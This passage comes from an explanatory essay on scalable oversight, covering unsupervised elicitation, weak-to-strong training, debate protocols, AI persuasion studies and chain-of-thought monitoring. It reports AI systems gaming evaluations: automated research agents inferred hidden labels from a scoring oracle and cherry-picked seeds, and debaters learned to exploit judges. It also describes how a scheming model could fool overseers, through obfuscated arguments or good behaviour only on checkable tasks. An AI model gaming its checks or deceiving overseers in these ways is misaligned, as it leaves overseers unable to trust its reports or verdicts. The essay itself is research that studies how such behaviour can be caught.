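But features other than truth could score just as well on the formula. If each prompt reports what some professor thinks, for example, whether the professor would agree also flips between the "Yes" and "No" versions. Even when the search does find truth, it doesn't show which end of the direction means "true".

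*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes *internal coherence maximisation*, which works on a whole set of labels at once. In the version for large datasets, the model first guesses a label for every question, and the procedure repairs contradictions, such as judging both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. It then splits the questions into groups and, for each group, trains the model on the labels of all the others, has the trained model relabel the group, and repairs any new contradictions. Over several rounds, labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest tend to flip. According to *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, models trained this way nearly match models trained with supervision.

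A model can improve by making its answers agree with one another, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains as a preference for simplicity. A set of answers is coherent if the pretrained model assigns it a high probability as a whole, and more probable sets have shorter descriptions. A set with a probability of one in eight takes three bits to write down, compared with ten bits for a probability of one in 1,024. Choosing the shorter description helps avoid fitting chance patterns in the data, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text estimates these probabilities well.

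But the answers most people would give are also likely, and often just as coherent, so the human simulator, which answers as people would, could pass this test too.

Checking a model's answers for consistency also requires knowing which answers to compare. A researcher can list the variants of a short question whose answers have to agree, but for a thousand-page report, the model would have to find the other questions that bear on its verdict. AISI lists as an open problem whether consistency over any fixed number of questions guarantees consistency overall.

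### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy. In the usual datasets, nothing stands out to the model more than truth does, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these features.

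They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with no training after pretraining, and did not let them reason before answering. Besides CCS, they tried a simpler search called PCA, which finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most. They also tried *bootstrapped prompting*, which uses the model's own labels from one round as examples in its next prompt. This takes much less computation than internal coherence maximisation and produces labels of similar accuracy. For easy-to-hard training, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, on labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger.

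Some results below use AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen good example above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Maths solutions, with a professor endorsing the right or wrong answer at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Maths solutions, with extra punctuation in one of the two | Most stayed within 5 points |
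| Maths solutions, with one of the two in a different tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political statements, with a prompt asking whether they are factually correct | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes followed political leaning more than fact |
| News comments, with a prompt asking whether they are sexually explicit | All except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as much or more |
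| Computer commands, with 99% or 100% safe examples in training | No AUROC above 0.75, except 0.87 for the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model |
| Maths solutions, with only correct ones in training | CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set |
| Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Every method was about as confident on the opinions as on the maths, or more so |

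The professor's opinion matched the right solution only half the time, so it carried no information, but most methods still followed it to some extent. Changes of punctuation and tense did much less damage. The researchers attribute this to a person's opinion standing out more in the model's processing. This is a problem for the agency, because the proxy it fears is what an expert would believe.

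The political statements came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Although the prompt was a plain question about factual correctness, the methods did not find the right feature.

The computer commands resemble a real audit, in which nearly everything is fine and the overseer is looking for the rare exception. A few methods can't handle this imbalance even in principle. If every claim in the training set is true, then every "Yes" prompt is true and every "No" prompt is false, so the step in CCS that removes the trace of the words "Yes" and "No" should also remove the trace of truth. The same reasoning applies if every claim is false, but there CCS and PCA did as well as usual or better, which surprised the researchers. The easy-to-hard probe avoided the problem because it wasn't trained on the commands. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS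 could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set. Results on the commands were fairly poor even with balanced training. In their own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute this to features such as answer length.

On questions with no determinate answer, such as political ones, a good method would give every opinion a middling score, while giving extreme scores to right and wrong maths solutions. The researchers measured the share of the overall variation in scores that came from within the maths. This share would approach 100% if the opinions all scored near the maths average, and would be 50% if the two kinds of question had identical scores. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method came out below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS had mostly learned to tell maths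 from politics, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained on the right labels, with opinions labelled halfway between right and wrong, did well, so the activations did contain the distinction.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first, *ensembling*, pools the scores of many probes (128 or 256) in the hope that some track the truth even if the most obvious one doesn't. The second combines approaches, for example by training one probe on the CCS formula and easy labelled questions together, or by using the easy questions to weight the probes in an ensemble. An ensemble of PCA probes avoided the influence of political leaning but didn't do the same for the news comments, and no method handled all three challenges reliably.

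These models were small by the standards of 2026, and they had to answer without reasoning first. The tests also left out weak-to-strong training and any method that retrains the whole model. The easy-to-hard probe improved so much from the smaller Llama to the larger one that a current model might do a good deal better, but the agency would have trouble finding out whether it did. Canavan and colleagues warn that these methods can fail silently, because people need them most where there are no labels to expose the failure. A method that had learned to track political leaning would still give the agency confident, consistent verdicts.

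### Automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on the weak-to-strong problem in parallel. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor and student models were small, with half a billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. Their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, which is close to the task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

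In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combines several ideas from this section. It runs CCS on the student to check each label, gives more weight to the labels that match the CCS result, and then adjusts the student until its verdict reverses when the two answers are swapped.

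But the agents had help that the agency could never have. Although they couldn't see the correct labels, they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score computed from those labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a tool for tuning. Some agents openly abused it by changing one answer at a time and working out the true label from whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best.

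A fairer test is whether the ideas work on new data. The best one also worked for judging maths and code, while a second worked for maths but failed on code. The team also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that asking the larger model for a one-word choice gave too weak a signal, so this is not strong evidence that the idea fails at scale.

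In the maths and code tasks, the agents found shortcuts, for example that the most common answer to a maths problem is usually right, or that a program's style reveals which model wrote it and so how likely it is to work. The researchers had set aside maths questions from another source and harder code questions from the same source to catch such shortcuts, but the shortcuts worked on those too. None of the researchers had predicted them. If the agency's referee did well on reports from an unfamiliar field, that would be reassuring, but it could be using a shortcut that works in both fields.

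### The true task and the training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues separate the *true task*, which the developer wants a model to perform, from the *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to train on. (A training proxy is a task, unlike the proxies discussed so far, which are features a verdict might depend on.) In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that learned to predict those results well might come to understand what drives honest behaviour, which would help with the true task. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the model may learn only what affects their results.

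The agency's true task is judging thousand-page reports, but it trains the referee on a proxy, judging the 1,000 reports that experts have labelled. The agency can't measure how well skill transfers from the proxy to the true task without scoring the referee on the true task, and if it could do that, it wouldn't have needed the proxy.

This is why every experiment in this section uses questions with known answers. Calculating PGR requires a ceiling, measuring the supervision gap requires hard questions with labels, and Canavan and colleagues had to know which claims were true to show that their methods had missed them. The researchers hide the answers from the model, as if nobody knew them, and then use them to check the results. Hase and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

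The agency could run its own rehearsal by training the referee on its 500 shortest reports and testing it on the 500 longest. If the referee were right on 95% of the short reports and 93% of the long ones, that would be good evidence that length alone doesn't make it unreliable. But experts were able to check all 1,000 reports, so neither half includes an unsound report that would still convince them after a full examination. Splitting the reports by subject or difficulty would have the same limitation.

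The agency could also test the referee on reports that are too hard for undergraduates but not for experts. It would train the referee on the undergraduates' labels, including their mistakes, and use the experts' labels only for scoring. If the referee sided with the experts wherever the two groups disagreed, it would not simply have learned to copy the undergraduates. Burns and colleagues suggest something similar, with third-grade pupils supervising a strong model. The agency would then have to argue that the thousand-page reports are beyond experts in roughly the way the shorter ones are beyond undergraduates. The analogy may not hold, because the referee may know much more about how experts think than about how undergraduates do.

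The gap in difficulty may also be smaller than it looks. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh points out that questions nobody can check aren't always harder than the ones people can. Designing secure cryptography may be just as difficult as making advanced AI safe, but people have worked on it for longer and know better how to judge the results. Developers could train models on difficult subjects with reliable feedback and hope that the skill carries over to a similar subject that is about as difficult but harder to check. Ansh expects this to be easier than getting skill to carry from easy questions to hard ones. The agency could look for old reports that are as intricate as its new ones but whose conclusions later work has settled.

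Ansh adds that a scheming model could probably tell which subject is checkable, behave well on it and cause trouble on the other. He is unsure how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on such a model.

### Would broader training be enough?

Some people expect this problem to shrink by itself as developers add more kinds of task to reinforcement learning. They expect most of these tasks to have checkable results, and the skills that models learn to spread to everything else, including questions of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view.

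The most familiar evidence that training carries over to harder questions is that models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing good prose, for which nobody has a formula. Hase and colleagues found that a few easy examples were enough to bring out knowledge on much harder questions. The honesty training described earlier also spread to situations it had never covered. Wen and colleagues' agents chose their own experiments and succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which looks rather like scientific judgement.

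Bowkis and colleagues answer that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Most readers can tell a clear paragraph from a muddled one, so developers have plenty of reliable feedback on writing and have trained models on it directly. A model's good writing therefore doesn't show that skill carried over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Much the same is true of the agents, which could use a score to check whether each idea had worked.

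This reply weakens the evidence but does not refute the prediction. A better test would use a task on which human approval is known to mislead, and exclude feedback on that task from training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. A developer could give the model the notes and results from halfway through such a project, ask what the evidence supports, and compare its answer with what the field later established. The optimists would have the evidence they now lack if models trained on a wider range of checkable tasks did steadily better at this, most clearly where reviewers at the time had been wrong. That evidence would still cover only questions that somebody eventually answered.

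## What can debate and other scalable oversight methods establish about a verdict?

The agency could use scalable oversight to help people check the verdicts, rather than rely on the referee's skill carrying over to thousand-page reports. Most of these methods break a large judgement into smaller questions that a person can handle, and use other models to answer those questions or argue about them.

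### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

In *iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model:

1. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as "Did the analysts merge the datasets correctly?"
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
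4. The developer trains a new model to give that answer directly. The person then uses copies of the new model to tackle harder questions.

If the person asks ten questions in each round, three rounds combine the work of 1,000 basic answers into one answer. Mistakes build up, however. If basic answers are right 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and a conclusion needs 100 of them to be right, the chance that none is wrong is about 37%. The method also assumes that hard questions can be split up. Researchers study this as *factored cognition*, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person dividing a task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

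*Recursive reward modelling*, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues in the same year, keeps the usual training method but gives the reviewers better tools. The developer first trains helper models on jobs people can evaluate, such as finding statistical mistakes or summarising an appendix. Reviewers use these helpers when they score a harder job, and the developer trains a reward model on their scores. A model trained with that reward can then help reviewers score an even harder job.

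In both methods, a reviewer who can't check a helper's answer has to trust it. *Debate* gives the reviewer two models instead and rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two agents to argue over a question or a proposed action in a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information.

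The judge in a debate only has to settle the last point in dispute, not answer the original question. Suppose one model defends a thousand-page report and another attacks it. The attacker says that the analysts merged two datasets wrongly on page 600. The defender replies that every patient had a unique number, so the merge was safe. The attacker then names two patients with the same number. A judge who knows little about statistics can check this by looking up those two rows.

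Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how much debate could help a judge. Without a debate, a judge who can read a proposed proof can settle problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a reasonably short proof that the judge can check quickly. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

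Debate can let a judge settle a claim whose written proof would be too long to read. In a board game with 30 legal moves at each turn, a game of 40 turns can go about 10⁵⁹ ways, and a written proof that the first player can force a win would have to cover every possible reply. In a debate, one side claims that a particular move wins, the other chooses the reply that it thinks refutes the claim, and they alternate until the game ends. The judge sees one line of 40 moves and only has to recognise who won. If both sides play perfectly, that line is enough to settle the claim, because the losing side could choose any reply and still couldn't find one that avoided the loss.

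More recently, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, a judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits (yes-or-no units of information) of the transcript of a suitable debate. For a circuit with a million gates, that is at most 23 bits. But a bit in this theorem is much easier to judge than a disputed claim about a clinical trial.

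The 2018 paper's only experiment was small. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the debaters competed to convince it. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### What if the debaters are not all-powerful?

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that the 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real models have limited computing power, and an honest one might need far more computation to defend the truth than to find it.

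*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect to do better even when its computing time is limited. The task must be one that developers can write as a fixed procedure, though steps can ask for a human judgement. In one version, set out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the defender makes a claim about each step in turn, and the opponent can stop it at any point and dispute the latest claim. The judge then decides only that claim. "Doubly efficient" means that the debaters need only a reasonable amount of computation, and that the judge consults human judgement far less often than someone carrying out the whole procedure would. *How to Avoid Debate* develops similar protocols with only one model, so an opponent may not always be necessary.

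Nobody has a fixed procedure for deciding whether a research report is sound, so the defender has to choose how to divide up its argument. A dishonest defender can divide it in a way that hides a mistake.

### One flawed step in a thousand

Suppose a model defends an unsound report with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 500 to have a 50% chance. If the model's opponent in a debate can point to the false step, the judge needs to check only that one. If the opponent can narrow it down to 20 steps, ten checks give the judge a 50% chance. Debate therefore depends on an opponent that can locate the flaw, or at least narrow it down to a few steps.

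*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which one step is false but neither debater can feasibly work out which. In its example, from the researcher Beth Barnes, a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater splits the claim into smaller ones, each saying that the number has no factor in a certain range. Only one of these is false. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, because some tests do so without revealing a factor. But to say which claim is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

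In that example the judge could run the test. Most arguments have no such test, and the judge has to decide what to do when an opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Siding with the defender lets obfuscated arguments win, while siding with the opponent means that any honest argument loses to an opponent that claims to sense a hidden flaw.

*Prover-estimator debate* has the opponent give each step a probability of being true, so the opponent no longer has to pick out the false step. An opponent that suspects one mistake among 1,000 steps can give each of them 99.9%. These estimates imply one expected error, so the opponent can doubt the conclusion without knowing where the error is. The defender has to show that a particular estimate is wrong. If the defender can't locate the flaw either, it has little to gain, because the estimates for the 999 true steps are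 only a tenth of a percentage point too low.

The alignment team at UK AISI warns that solutions of this kind may need strict assumptions about *stability*. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 essential steps isn't stable, because tiny doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole. An honest defender with a long but correct proof could therefore have trouble winning. The team also lists as an open question whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice when AI systems debate.

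### When weaker models are the judges

Most experiments on debate use a form of sandwiching, with judges who know less than the debaters. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for one answer. In many of these experiments, the researchers assign that model the wrong answer half the time.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Model judges got 76% right and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. But the debaters could quote the story, so the judges may have done better mainly because they saw evidence they otherwise couldn't. Kenton and colleagues tested this in the same year on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where weaker judges could see the whole problem. The gains over consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, were smaller, and debate didn't consistently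 beat judges who simply answered the questions themselves. The agency's reviewers are between these two cases, since they can open the report at any page but won't have time to read most of it.

Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between overseer and model grows, using four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. When the overseen model was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of the other games. Success rates fell further as the overseen model became stronger.

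A newer experiment helps explain why the results vary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a strong model programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Neither debater had to defend a position it rejected, which also made consultancy a fairer comparison. On a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

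The successful pairs were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other pairs, judges checked much less once a critic joined in, and treated its disagreement as testimony to be summarised. Where debate worked, it helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so the agency might get most of it by commissioning one independent critique of each verdict. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a law, and that they tested only tasks whose answers a program could check.

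### When people are the judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in all. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of specific statements about each, one true and one false. About half of the participants started with a mistaken view of the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again.

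| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then combined answers by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then combined answers by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions was not. Discussing the debate in a group did not make judges more accurate, since 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after.

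The headline result is weaker than it looks because the debate group started at 41%, well below chance on a choice between two statements. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The percentages are also consistent with a group of just 92 people, which would give the final 57.6% a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way, a range that includes chance. The consultancy group seems to have had 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups could also be luck. The improvement within the debate group is still evidence in favour of debate, but 58% accuracy is too low for an agency to rely on when approving reports.

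Of the people who had read a debate, 61% were right. Among the little over a quarter of them who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. The agency could act on confident decisions and send the rest for further study, though it would have to confirm that confident readers are also more accurate on its longest reports.

Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more judges didn't reliably help either. On panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. On panels of different models, they switched more often when they were wrong.

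Presentation also sways human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in detective stories. Rhetorical changes to one side's arguments moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study used only changes that had already swayed at least one model judge, so we can't infer from it how far an ordinary debate would mislead people. But training rewards whatever wins, so debaters could learn to make such changes without anyone intending it.

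### What superhuman persuasion means for a judge

The models may also be better at persuasion than any person the judge has met. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The human persuaders could win large cash prizes. In text conversations about British policy questions, AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the elite debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

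AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent hours practising against it. These limits also cut the checkable claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

People in these conversations were poor at noticing when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

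These results are most worrying for consultancy and for the common practice of asking a model to explain its own verdict. In both cases, the judge hears only one advocate, which can make claims much faster than the judge can check them. In a debate between two equally capable models, this advantage should roughly cancel out. But if a judge can't tell whether a claim is true, hearing another model call it false may not help unless the judge then looks it up. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped only when judges checked the critic's claims.

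Strict length limits therefore seem sensible, and Carro and colleagues used them. But some true conclusions need long arguments, so a tight limit could also disadvantage the honest side.

Changing someone's view of a policy is different from misleading a reviewer who is paid to find mistakes. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That fading would help the agency little, since its reviewers have to decide soon after reading the arguments.

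### Training on debates

Developers could use debate to train a model as well as to check its answers, with the judge's decisions as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model, rather than a person, judges the answers. In the ordinary version, accuracy rose and then collapsed as the trained model learned to exploit the judge. With debate training, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there.

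A method that doesn't need to be stopped at the right moment would be valuable to the agency because, as the weak-to-strong experiments showed, a developer without correct labels can't tell when to stop training. However, accuracy levelled off below what training on the true answers achieved, and nobody yet knows whether the benefit extends to questions without known answers. Carro and colleagues describe another experiment from 2026 in which training against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

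### Other ways to help an overseer

Some proposals don't use an opposing debater. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues discuss giving human raters an AI assistant that points out flaws. They also discuss *hybridisation*, where people and models rate answers separately and each question goes to whichever is likely to be more reliable on it. Hybridisation requires predicting which will be more reliable, and that prediction is hard to test on a question nobody can check.

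*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the fact that experts can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that field. If the specialist rules it out, the overseer records whether the model avoided that answer. If the model avoids it in a fraction q of these cases, its estimated accuracy on them is (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

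With four options and a q of 95%, the estimate is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. This works because a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist ruled out, so a model that is wrong 15% of the time should be caught 5% of the time. The overseer needs about 3.4 times as many of these labels as ordinary ones for an equally precise estimate. Specialists also have to be right about their own fields. The method estimates how often a model is right, but doesn't show whether any particular verdict is correct.

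A second model can also help flag mistakes using little compute. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) runs one model's answer through another model and measures how improbable each word is under the second model. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, this picked out wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty and 0.5 for guessing. The second model had to be different from the first, but not more capable. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters. The method also can't detect a mistake that both models would make. For example, two referees trained on the agency's 1,000 reports might agree on every thousand-page report because both had learned what convinces experts.

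### Checks with known error rates

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) try to quantify the remaining risk of error. A person questions a model about a claim and carries out small checks on its replies. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. Each passed check adds evidence until the total crosses a threshold set in advance. The calculation allows for the chance that a false claim passes a check by luck and the chance that the person carries out a check badly.

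One example is checking a matrix product, a large table of numbers computed from two others. A random test catches a wrong product at least half the time and takes much less work than redoing the multiplication. Suppose the person checking overlooks a failed test 10% of the time. A wrong product then passes one test with a probability of at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and passes six tests at most 0.55⁶ = 2.8% of the time. But each test also adds a chance of rejecting a correct product by mistake. If that chance is 2% per test, a correct product passes all six with a probability of 0.98⁶, or about 89%.

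The guarantee holds however clever or dishonest the model is, and the person doesn't need to know how it reached its answer. But it requires a check with a known chance of catching a false claim. In the argument with one false step in 1,000, checking a random step misses the error 99.9% of the time. It would take about 3,000 such checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, which is slower than reading all 1,000 steps. For most of what makes a research report sound or unsound, nobody has a check like the matrix test.

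Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on people. In simulations where a second model did the checking, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all.

### Four claims about one verdict

When a referee's verdict survives one of these procedures, the agency might draw any of four conclusions, and they need different evidence.

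| Method | The verdict is correct | The argument shown is sound | The model reached the verdict for those reasons | The model would judge as well without the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Yes, if the opponent can find any decisive flaw and the judge rules correctly on it | Yes, on the same assumptions | No | No, unless later tests show it |
| Amplification and recursive reward modelling | Yes, if the helpers are right and people combine their answers properly | Only the parts that somebody checks | No | No, unless later tests show it |
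| Checks with known error rates | Yes, with a stated risk, if the error rates are right | Only if the checks test the argument itself | No | No |
| Partitioned supervision | On average only, if specialists know their own fields | No | No | Yes, on questions like those sampled |
| Disagreement between models | Weakly, if the models make different mistakes | No | No | No |

A verdict can be correct even if the argument for it is unsound. OpenAI's mathematical preprints contained mistaken arguments for conclusions that still held after revision. In a debate, an honest model that makes one careless mistake may lose even though its verdict is right.

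None of these methods shows why the model gave its verdict. A model could approve a report because it recognises a famous laboratory, then produce an excellent statistical defence of it. The judge would be right to accept that defence, but it would be no guide to what the model will do when a famous laboratory publishes something unsound. (Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

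The last column matters most if the agency plans to use debate only in training and then let the referee work alone. UK AISI's team says that to justify trust in a model trained this way, a developer would have to show that the model has learned to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers when models play it well, that the model's behaviour stays much the same after training, and that being right most of the time is good enough for the purpose.

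How much harm a referee's errors do depends on how they are distributed. If a referee is right 99.9% of the time, 10,000 verdicts will contain about ten mistakes. These might do little harm if they are scattered at random, but a scheming referee could choose which ten reports to get wrong, and they might all be about one dangerous drug. The team also notes that debate targets correct answers rather than honest ones.

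Sandwiching can test some of these claims where an answer key exists. But UK AISI's team warns that these methods may work unusually well on tasks people can easily oversee, in which case the tests would miss failures on other tasks.

### When the pieces still need judgement

Dividing a question can leave pieces whose answers nobody can look up. Bowkis and colleagues object that most of these methods assume a person can give a clear and correct answer to each piece. In their example, a reviewer has to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. The agency's reviewers might have to decide how relevant a result in mice is to patients. Experts disagree about such questions even when they have all the facts.

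Bowkis and colleagues answer their own objection by saying that division still helps if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of the research they have in mind. I think their answer is right, but the pieces have to be much easier. Suppose a reviewer judges whole reports correctly 60% of the time. If a report divides into five pieces that all have to be right, and the reviewer judges each piece correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is no better than judging the report whole. At 95% per piece, the chance rises to 77%. These figures assume independent errors, and combining pieces that share assumptions is harder. Zhang and colleagues describe an early experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid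 arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that the combined verdict was unreliable.

In a debate, the judge rules only on the piece in dispute, which seems to avoid this multiplication, but a debater trained to win will look for the piece that the judge is most likely to get wrong. A judge who is right about 95% of pieces could then decide nearly every debate wrongly, because the disputes would be about the other 5%.

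UK AISI's team has suggested a partial defence, which assumes that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions. The protocol would check whether that many wrong answers could reverse the outcome and, if so, mark the result as uncertain. The agency would then get fewer verdicts, and it would still have to estimate how often its reviewers are wrong about questions nobody has been able to check.

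## Do a model's stated reasons show why it reached its verdict?

Debate and related methods test a verdict, or an argument for it, without showing what led the referee there. But like most current models, the referee writes out its working in ordinary language before it answers. This *chain of thought*, or trace, looks like an account of how it reached the verdict. If the trace for a thousand-page report reads "the merge on page 600 is wrong, so the survival figures can't be right", a reviewer will naturally take that as the reason for the verdict "not supported".

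The reasoning a model writes out before its verdict may well be the reason for that verdict. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* how this text can be part of the computation. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. If a task requires a long enough series of steps that depend on each other, the model therefore has to write down intermediate results, much as a person doing long division writes down the remainders.

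A model doesn't have to write out shorter chains of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model *needs* to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. Tracing an error through forty tables probably needs written working, but recognising the name of a famous laboratory doesn't. The trace may therefore be incomplete, and the influence that worries the agency most could be the easiest to leave out. The trace can also be a justification of a verdict that the model had in effect settled on before it started writing.

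Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that some companies give users a summary in place of the model's reasoning trace. A summary can leave out the hedging and backtracking that a reader would need to judge how confident the model was.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and *monitorable* if an observer can use it to predict or detect the behaviour they care about.

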